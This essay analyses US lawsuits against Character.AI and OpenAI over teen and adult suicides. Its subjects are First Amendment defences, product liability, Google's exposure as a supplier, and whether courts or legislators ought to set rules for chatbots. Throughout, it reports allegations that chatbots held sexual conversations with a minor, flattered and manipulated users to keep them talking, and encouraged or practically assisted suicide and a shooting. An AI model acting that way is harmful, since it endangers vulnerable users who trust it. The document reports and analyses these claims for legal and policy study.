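Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida faulted the defendants for relying on analogies. They had compared Character.AI to video games, which the Supreme Court protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) because games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. Conway wanted them to explain how text from a large language model, which generates words by statistical prediction, does the same. FIRE considers the answer obvious because a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen has a character, dialogue and a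 storyline.

Conway then turned to *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as expression. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that when people write a rule for removing certain posts, the algorithm merely carries out their choice. She left open whether a human has made an expressive choice when a company asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the model decide what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second situation and was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage".

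Calvert objects that Barrett was asking whether a platform makes an editorial choice when software sorts other people's posts, whereas *Garcia* concerned new words generated for a user. More importantly, Conway had just said that the rights at stake belonged to users. If they do, it is odd to look for a human editor at the company. FIRE adds that Barrett wrote only for herself and said only that the First Amendment implications "might" differ.

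This is a good criticism. Conway could reply that a right to receive speech applies only if there is speech to receive, but she never explained why a reader's interest in a text should depend on how it was produced.

### When an app is a product

Conway was more definite about product liability. Courts generally separate ideas, which are not products, from the thing that delivers them. She cited a Florida case in which the plaintiff blamed a pedestrian's injury on the distracting design of Lyft's driver app. The judge treated the app as a product because the claim did not concern any idea in it.

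Garcia's complaint covered both content and design. She objected to the chatbot's sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also objected that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and used human mannerisms such as stuttering and a simulated typing indicator. Conway held that the app was a product only to the extent that the claims arose from its design and not from "ideas or expressions within the app".

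She added that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the design defects. This is the weakest part of her reasoning, because a similar point applies to any book, which can't affect readers unless it is printed and sold. In *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), which FIRE cites, a federal judge in Illinois rejected a similar argument about addictive video games. He compared it to claiming that a law against ending chapters on cliffhangers would not affect a book's content.

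The limit to design also applied only to the product claims. Garcia's separate negligence claim depended on what the messages contained, because it was based on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16. Conway let it proceed because neither side had properly argued whether the messages broke that law. A ruling that output is speech would have put this claim at much greater risk than the claim about age checks.

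### How TJL described the order

TJL published its statement, *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), on the day the order was filed. It correctly reported that the company could assert its users' rights and that the defendants had failed to persuade the court that protected speech caused the harm, but it went further than the order on three points.

TJL wrote that "the First Amendment does not apply here" and that the outputs are unprotected because no human intention lies behind them. Judge Conway did not decide either point. She declined to call the output speech at that early stage but could still do so once she had evidence. She agreed with the defendants that Garcia's intent requirement came from the test for conduct, such as flag burning, not the test for words. She did conclude that all speech must be expressive, but she did not say that a human must intend each message.

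**Products.** TJL wrote that Character.AI's LLM "is a product". Conway's holding concerned the app, not the underlying model, and covered only claims about design.

TJL wrote that co-founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas were subject to the court's jurisdiction because of their personal involvement. But Conway had only postponed that question. She gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence and allowed the two men to renew their objection afterwards.

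The winning party's press statement is advocacy, and anyone who relies on it will believe in a precedent that doesn't exist.

### The reply that nobody intends the words

The plaintiffs' most ambitious reply is that chatbot output isn't speech. Garcia's lawyers argued that LLMs have no intentions in the human sense. They cited a 1980s appeal over Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners said a business licence requirement violated free speech (Bomboy, 2025, *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*). The judges refused to hear a claim on the cat's behalf because he was not a person. Character Technologies answered that a humorous footnote about a cat didn't address the rights of listeners.

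Matthew Bergman, SMVLC's founder and TJL's co-counsel, told Bloomberg Government that generative AI is "purely a process of statistical correlation" and doesn't communicate anyone's thoughts. A University of Colorado law clinic filed a brief supporting Garcia on behalf of three youth groups. According to Grigic's *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*, the groups compared chatbot output to works without a human author, which copyright law doesn't protect. They also argued that the court needed evidence about the technology before it could decide.

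Bergman is right that no employee chose the words Sewell read. But employees do choose how a chatbot behaves, and the plaintiffs' design defect claim depends on those choices. FIRE points out that Garcia herself called the output the defendants' words in her complaint and attributed it to "deliberate programming decisions". The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a company can decide that its chatbot should flatter people without deciding what it will tell them. Still, the plaintiffs will find it awkward to defend both before a jury.

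The larger problem is that this reply would permit too much government restriction of chatbot output. Bambauer repeats Volokh's hypothetical about whether Florida could ban ChatGPT from criticising Governor Ron DeSantis. If output isn't speech and users have no right to receive it, there would be no obvious First Amendment objection to such a ban, and few judges are likely to accept that result.

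Defamation law also supports treating chatbot output as speech. FIRE argues that output can't defame anyone unless it is speech, because defamation requires a false statement. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that Google failed in July to end a suit over false statements by its AI. But speakers can be liable for what they say, so a finding that output is speech would not by itself defeat the families' claims.

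### The reply about design

The plaintiffs' case is stronger when they accept, for argument's sake, that chatbot output is speech. A court can require an age check before romantic role-play without disapproving of any idea. Bergman also finds it repugnant that a minor could have a constitutional right to be groomed by "a mechanistic predator". The law partly supports him, because governments have more power to regulate sexual material when the audience is children.

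*McCollum* is a serious obstacle for the suits against OpenAI, because published decisions of California's appeals courts bind the state's trial judges. But the judges in *McCollum* had to distinguish *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station. The station had offered prizes to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The *McCollum* judges stressed that Osbourne had not interacted with particular listeners or urged them on in real time. ChatGPT responds to what one identifiable person has just written, so TJL can argue that its cases are closer to *Weirum*.

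### Speech that assists suicide or crime

Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Government that speech can still be incitement, a threat or sexual exploitation, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide.

In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), Massachusetts's highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend by text and phone to kill himself, including when he lost his nerve. The judges rejected her free speech defence because her words were integral to the crime.

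*State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) helps both sides. A former nurse had posed online as a suicidal woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. The Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the state's bans on encouraging and advising suicide because they covered too much protected speech. It kept the ban on assisting suicide, which a person can violate with words alone. On that reasoning, a chatbot's practical help with a suicide would be easier to punish than its praise for one.

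In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that it intended criminals to use the book.

These precedents are hard to apply because they depend on intent. Carter and Melchert-Dinkel knew whom they were addressing and wanted that person to die, whereas nobody at OpenAI knew Adam Raine or wished him harm. Four of the suits against OpenAI rely on California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, but the *McCollum* court read that law as requiring intentional participation in the suicide. The plaintiffs' insistence that no human meant the chatbot's words makes it harder to fit those words into an exception that requires intent. They would have to argue that it is enough for a company to know its product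 sometimes encourages suicide.

### Which claims would survive

An AEI article suggests that courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to AI disclosure requirements and age checks that don't depend on content. Under that test, a rule must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech, avoid burdening much more speech than necessary and leave people other ways to communicate. A well-designed rule has a reasonable chance of passing. Damages claims are not regulations, but judges are likely to draw a similar line between claims that target a message and claims that don't.

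No court has yet sorted the allegations against Character.AI and OpenAI this way, so the table is an estimate based on the precedents above.

| Allegation | Would it survive if output is speech? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No age checks or reporting tools | Probably | A jury need not judge any message |
| No warning to users or parents | Probably | The claim concerns known risks of the product |
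| Misleading marketing by the company | Probably | The Constitution doesn't protect deceptive advertising |
| Inadequate safety testing | Partly | Testing is conduct, but the harm still came through words |
| Memory and constant availability | Partly | These are functions, though they also shape conversations |
| Sexual messages to a minor | Possibly | Children's access to sexual material gets less protection |
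| No cut-off when a user describes a suicide plan | Uncertain | The user's danger triggers the duty, but a cut-off also stops lawful talk |
| Humanlike manner and sycophancy | Uncertain | A jury can't identify flattery without reading the replies |
| Practical help with a suicide | Possibly | It may count as assistance, if intent can be shown |
| Praise or encouragement of suicide | Probably not | It is closest to the songs and games that courts have protected |

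The claims safest from a free speech defence are of little use to many of TJL's clients. An age check might have kept Sewell off Character.AI, but it would not have helped Zane Shamblin, who was 23, or Allan Brooks, who was 48. The adults' cases depend much more on sycophancy and on what ChatGPT told them. Their chat logs are the best evidence of causation, but also the evidence most likely to prompt a free speech defence.

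### Rulings since Garcia

The question remained open in early December 2026. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* noted in July that courts had given no definitive guidance, partly because *Garcia* had settled. The April ruling in *Lyons* did not address speech, and there appears to be no public ruling on the question in the coordinated San Francisco suits.

The first ruling may come in a Florida federal suit by a widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says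 Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A decision for her would not necessarily help TJL's clients, because a judge could rule that the First Amendment doesn't protect help with a murder without deciding whether it protects a conversation about suicide.

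## Should courts and juries set the rules for chatbots?

Courts and juries are suited to deciding who should pay for past harm, but much less suited to writing detailed rules for how chatbots must work. The lawsuits drew attention to a danger that legislators had largely missed. But the court orders TJL proposes would need long-term supervision, and TJL concedes in a report it co-wrote that public officials are better placed than private plaintiffs to provide some of it.

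Regulation by litigation means using damages, settlements and court orders to obtain rules that no legislature or agency has adopted. The best-known example is tobacco. Stan (2026) recalls in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that almost every US state sued the industry in the 1990s. The settlements cost tobacco companies hundreds of billions of dollars and changed how they marketed and sold cigarettes.

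### The case against rules made by lawsuit

A trial resolves one dispute, so jurors in a suicide case consider a single death, knowing how the conversation ended, and don't meet the users whom similar conversations helped. Reason's *A Teen Killed Himself After Talking to a Chatbot* criticises the *Garcia* suit and quotes Jane Bambauer's view that Sewell Setzer's death does not justify making "a promising industry" protect everyone from "their own expressive explorations".

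California law partly addresses this objection. Under one of the state's two tests for a defective design, jurors decide whether the risks outweigh the benefits, so OpenAI could tell them about people ChatGPT has helped. Under the other, they decide whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, without considering its benefits.

Standards also differ between courts. Verfassungsblog's *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens* (2025) calls the outcome of such claims "highly uncertain", since courts have disagreed about when software counts as a product. OpenAI could therefore face strict liability for ChatGPT in one state and not in another. A company that doesn't want to run a different chatbot in each state may follow the strictest court, and one jury's verdict would then affect users across the country.

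Lawsuits are also slow. The first suits against OpenAI concern a model it was offering in April 2025, and no jury has heard any of them yet. If the parties settle, as they did in *Garcia*, the terms will bind only them, and other courts will have no ruling to follow. CEPA's *Can the Internet Be Childproofed* argues that verdicts against social media companies punish the companies without repairing anything, because the courts have not changed the platforms' design.

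Reason adds that liability would protect large companies from competition because only they could afford the necessary safeguards. The argument is plausible, but it applies to any expensive safety rule, including one passed by a legislature.

The objection about privacy is harder to answer. A company that fears damages needs to know which of its users are children and which are in danger, so it has a reason to check everyone's age and monitor everyone's conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in September 2025 that asking adults for identification would compromise their privacy, but thought the tradeoff worthwhile. Users who had no part in the lawsuits would lose privacy, and the threat of damages might also make chatbots avoid some subjects.

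### Dean Ball's defence of *Raine*

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy at the White House in 2025, has often criticised American injury law. But in Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, an essay written soon after the Raines sued, he described their case as "the tort system working as designed". (Tort is the law of civil wrongs, including negligence.)

Ball rates the *Raine* complaint well above a "vaguely similar" one against Character.AI, presumably *Garcia*. He considers *Raine* well reasoned and well written, and thinks its alleged facts clearly connect a death to a developer's actions. He doesn't develop the comparison, but the Raines allege that ChatGPT knowingly discussed their son's plan and gave him practical help, whereas Sewell's last exchange with Character.AI was about coming "home". TJL helped file both complaints, so it shares credit with Edelson for the one Ball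 admires.

He also recognises that the Raines want more than compensation. They asked the court to order OpenAI to:

- verify users' ages
- require parental consent and provide parental controls
- end conversations about self-harm or suicide methods automatically
- tell parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts
- build in refusals that users can't get around
- warn users about psychological dependency
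- stop marketing ChatGPT to minors without safety disclosures
- submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor

Ball says these demands amount to "public policy". He still sees a role for the courts, because they deal with harm that has already happened, while regulators often guess at future harm. His example is sycophancy, which he says neither the EU's AI Act nor the main bills in California and Colorado mentioned. This is a good point, although the EU law bans some forms of harmful manipulation by AI, which could cover the worst cases of sycophancy.

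Ball fears that unchecked lawsuits could "squash the American AI industry" and proposes legislation to guide courts in applying injury law to AI, without shielding developers from liability. He also wants technical standards of care for chatbots' interactions with children and people in mental distress. Under this approach, lawsuits would reveal the problem, and legislators and technical experts would write the general rule, which seems better than either side's usual position.

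### How far liability could reach: Google

Google did not make or distribute Character.AI. According to the *Garcia* complaint, the app's founders built an earlier chatbot model, LaMDA, while working at Google. Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the founders left to start their own company. In 2023 Google began supplying that company with cloud computing. In August 2024, about five months after Sewell's death, Google rehired the founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

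The plaintiffs argued that Google was liable both as a component supplier and for aiding and abetting Character Technologies. A component supplier can be liable if the part itself was defective, or if the supplier played a substantial role in building the part into a product and doing so made the product dangerous. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it.

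In *Order* (2025), Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted both theories as adequately pleaded. The complaint alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's processors. Conway said it would not be enough for Character Technologies to have merely used technology similar to what Google had made public.

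On the aiding and abetting claim, Conway thought Google's internal research into the dangers of its own models could support an inference that it knew Character.AI was defective. She also had to distinguish *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided terrorists by letting them use its platform like everyone else. She wrote that Google's services were available only to sophisticated customers and met Character Technologies' "specific needs".

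NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), two technology trade groups, objected to the second ruling in a brief supporting Google's request for an immediate appeal. They argued that Character Technologies had merely chosen and configured tools from Google's public catalogue, as any business customer does. If supplying such tools counts as substantial help, similar claims could reach Microsoft's cloud service, Cloudflare, which speeds up websites, and Stripe, which processes payments. None of these companies can review everything its customers do, and they might refuse some customers for fear of liability.

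The groups are right that tailoring a cloud service is weak evidence of complicity, but they overstate the ruling's reach. The ruling also required actual knowledge, and Stripe is unlikely to have studied the dangers of a customer's chatbot. Even Google's research concerned its own models, so the plaintiffs would still have had to prove that Google knew about Character.AI's defects. The brief did not challenge the component theory, which may matter more to companies that supply AI models because it doesn't require knowledge.

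Conway refused the appeal, and the case settled, so no higher court reviewed either theory. That leaves cloud companies with only one judge's preliminary view. The issue could return in San Francisco, where Microsoft is a defendant alongside OpenAI.

### TJL's reply

Tech Justice Law denies that it is inventing law. It says its lawyers "creatively apply long-established legal doctrines" and refuse to let free speech doctrine put AI products beyond regulation.

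History supports this. In 1916, New York's highest court let an injured driver sue a carmaker for negligence, half a century before Congress authorized federal car safety standards. Waiting for legislation would have left many injured people without a remedy. But TJL's premise is that software should be held to the same rules as a person, and this helps a court decide whether to impose liability, not which design to require. No person talks with hundreds of millions of people, so courts can't look to ordinary human conduct to decide how often a chatbot should interrupt a conversation or how many false alarms to accept.

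### What TJL wants courts to order

TJL's most detailed answer is a May 2026 report that Jain and three colleagues wrote with researchers from two universities. Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Technology Remedies*, reviewed nearly 100 earlier settlements and court orders and recommended remedies for social media and chatbot cases. They say the right combination depends on the case. For chatbots, the possible design changes include:

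- banning emotionally manipulative replies that keep users talking
- reducing sycophancy and the imitation of human behaviour
- giving minors, by default, a version without humanlike features
- limiting what a chatbot remembers within and between conversations
- barring the use of minors' personal data for targeted advertising

They also want an independent monitor with power to inspect records and interview employees, a public archive of company documents, and staff bonuses that do not reward harmful design. Companies would have to exempt some users from design changes for at least a year so that researchers could compare them with users who received the changes.

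This answers CEPA's complaint that verdicts don't repair anything. It also partly answers the complaint about hindsight, because the experiments would measure effects on many users, not only the person in the lawsuit.

However, the report mostly confirms the critics' main objection. A monitor who audits a company and develops standard measures of harm does much of a regulator's work. Chapman and colleagues write that courts are becoming "central actors in shaping technology policy", and they present this as an opportunity. Their co-author Ravi Iyer described a much larger ambition than compensating a family when he told USC Marshall that courts can now require technology companies to compete on whether their products improve people's lives.

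The report acknowledges that age checks can threaten privacy and exclude adults, that some children will get around them, and that monitors of police departments have had uneven results. It describes measurement remedies, such as the year-long experiments, as "better suited to attorneys general and regulatory agencies than to private litigation" because they need sustained oversight. Many of the precedents for the more ambitious remedies also come from governments. States obtained the tobacco and JUUL document archives, and the Justice Department obtained the police monitors.

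In their most damaging admission, Chapman and colleagues report that companies are cutting back internal studies of harm because plaintiffs use the results as evidence. If so, lawsuits are discouraging research that would make products safer. The proposed solution is to order companies to do the research, but such orders would apply only to companies that lose or settle.

### What changed after the suits

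No court appears to have ordered a chatbot company to redesign its product in any of TJL's cases. The companies have made changes, but the timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuits caused them.

Character.AI announced several safety features in the week *Garcia* began, including a notice after an hour of use. A year later it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, citing news reports and questions from regulators. The lawsuits had generated much of that news, so they probably contributed to the decision, but it is impossible to say how much.

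OpenAI withdrew an especially sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained. *Raine* was filed four months later, so it can't explain that decision. The suit probably did speed up OpenAI's parental controls, although the Federal Trade Commission also opened an inquiry into chatbots and minors between the suit and their release. OpenAI published plans for the controls on the day the Raines sued and released them the next month.

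In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to the Associated Press's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it’s hurting kids* (2026), the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of the version's protections did not work as intended. By then, parents, regulators and the press had put so much pressure on OpenAI that nobody can credit the new version to one group of lawsuits.

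California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has a clearer link to TJL's clients, because Megan Garcia campaigned for it before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025. It requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind known minors regularly that they are talking to a machine. Garcia might have campaigned without suing, but the case made her a national figure.

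SB 243 also lets injured users sue, so it relies on litigation as well as regulation. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go further by classifying AI systems as products under federal law, a classification that TJL has been asking judges to accept.

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of companion chatbots because he feared it could amount to a ban. Critics of regulation by litigation can fairly ask why a judge should impose restrictions that an elected governor has rejected. TJL could reply that vetoing new rules does not remove a company's existing duty of care.

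State governments have since brought their own cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight coordinated their complaints and share lawyers but filed separately, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a suit by Texas, bringing the total to at least ten states. The October complaints mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, and many of their allegations resemble those in the states' earlier case against Meta. TJL's suits came first, but that doesn't show they prompted the states to act.

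The clearest example of a lawsuit changing a product is the August 2026 settlement of the Meta case, although it concerns social media and state governments, not TJL, obtained it. Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026). Users under 18 will be limited to two hours a day, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m. and no visible "likes" (Smalley, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion*, 2026). Meta must also offer them a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm.

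These rules are as detailed as a statute, but they bind only Meta. Meta (2026) immediately urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt them. OpenAI responded similarly to the October suits, telling the Associated Press that it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry -- not just one company". That is a fair criticism of settlements, though OpenAI would have an obvious interest in making it even if it were wrong.
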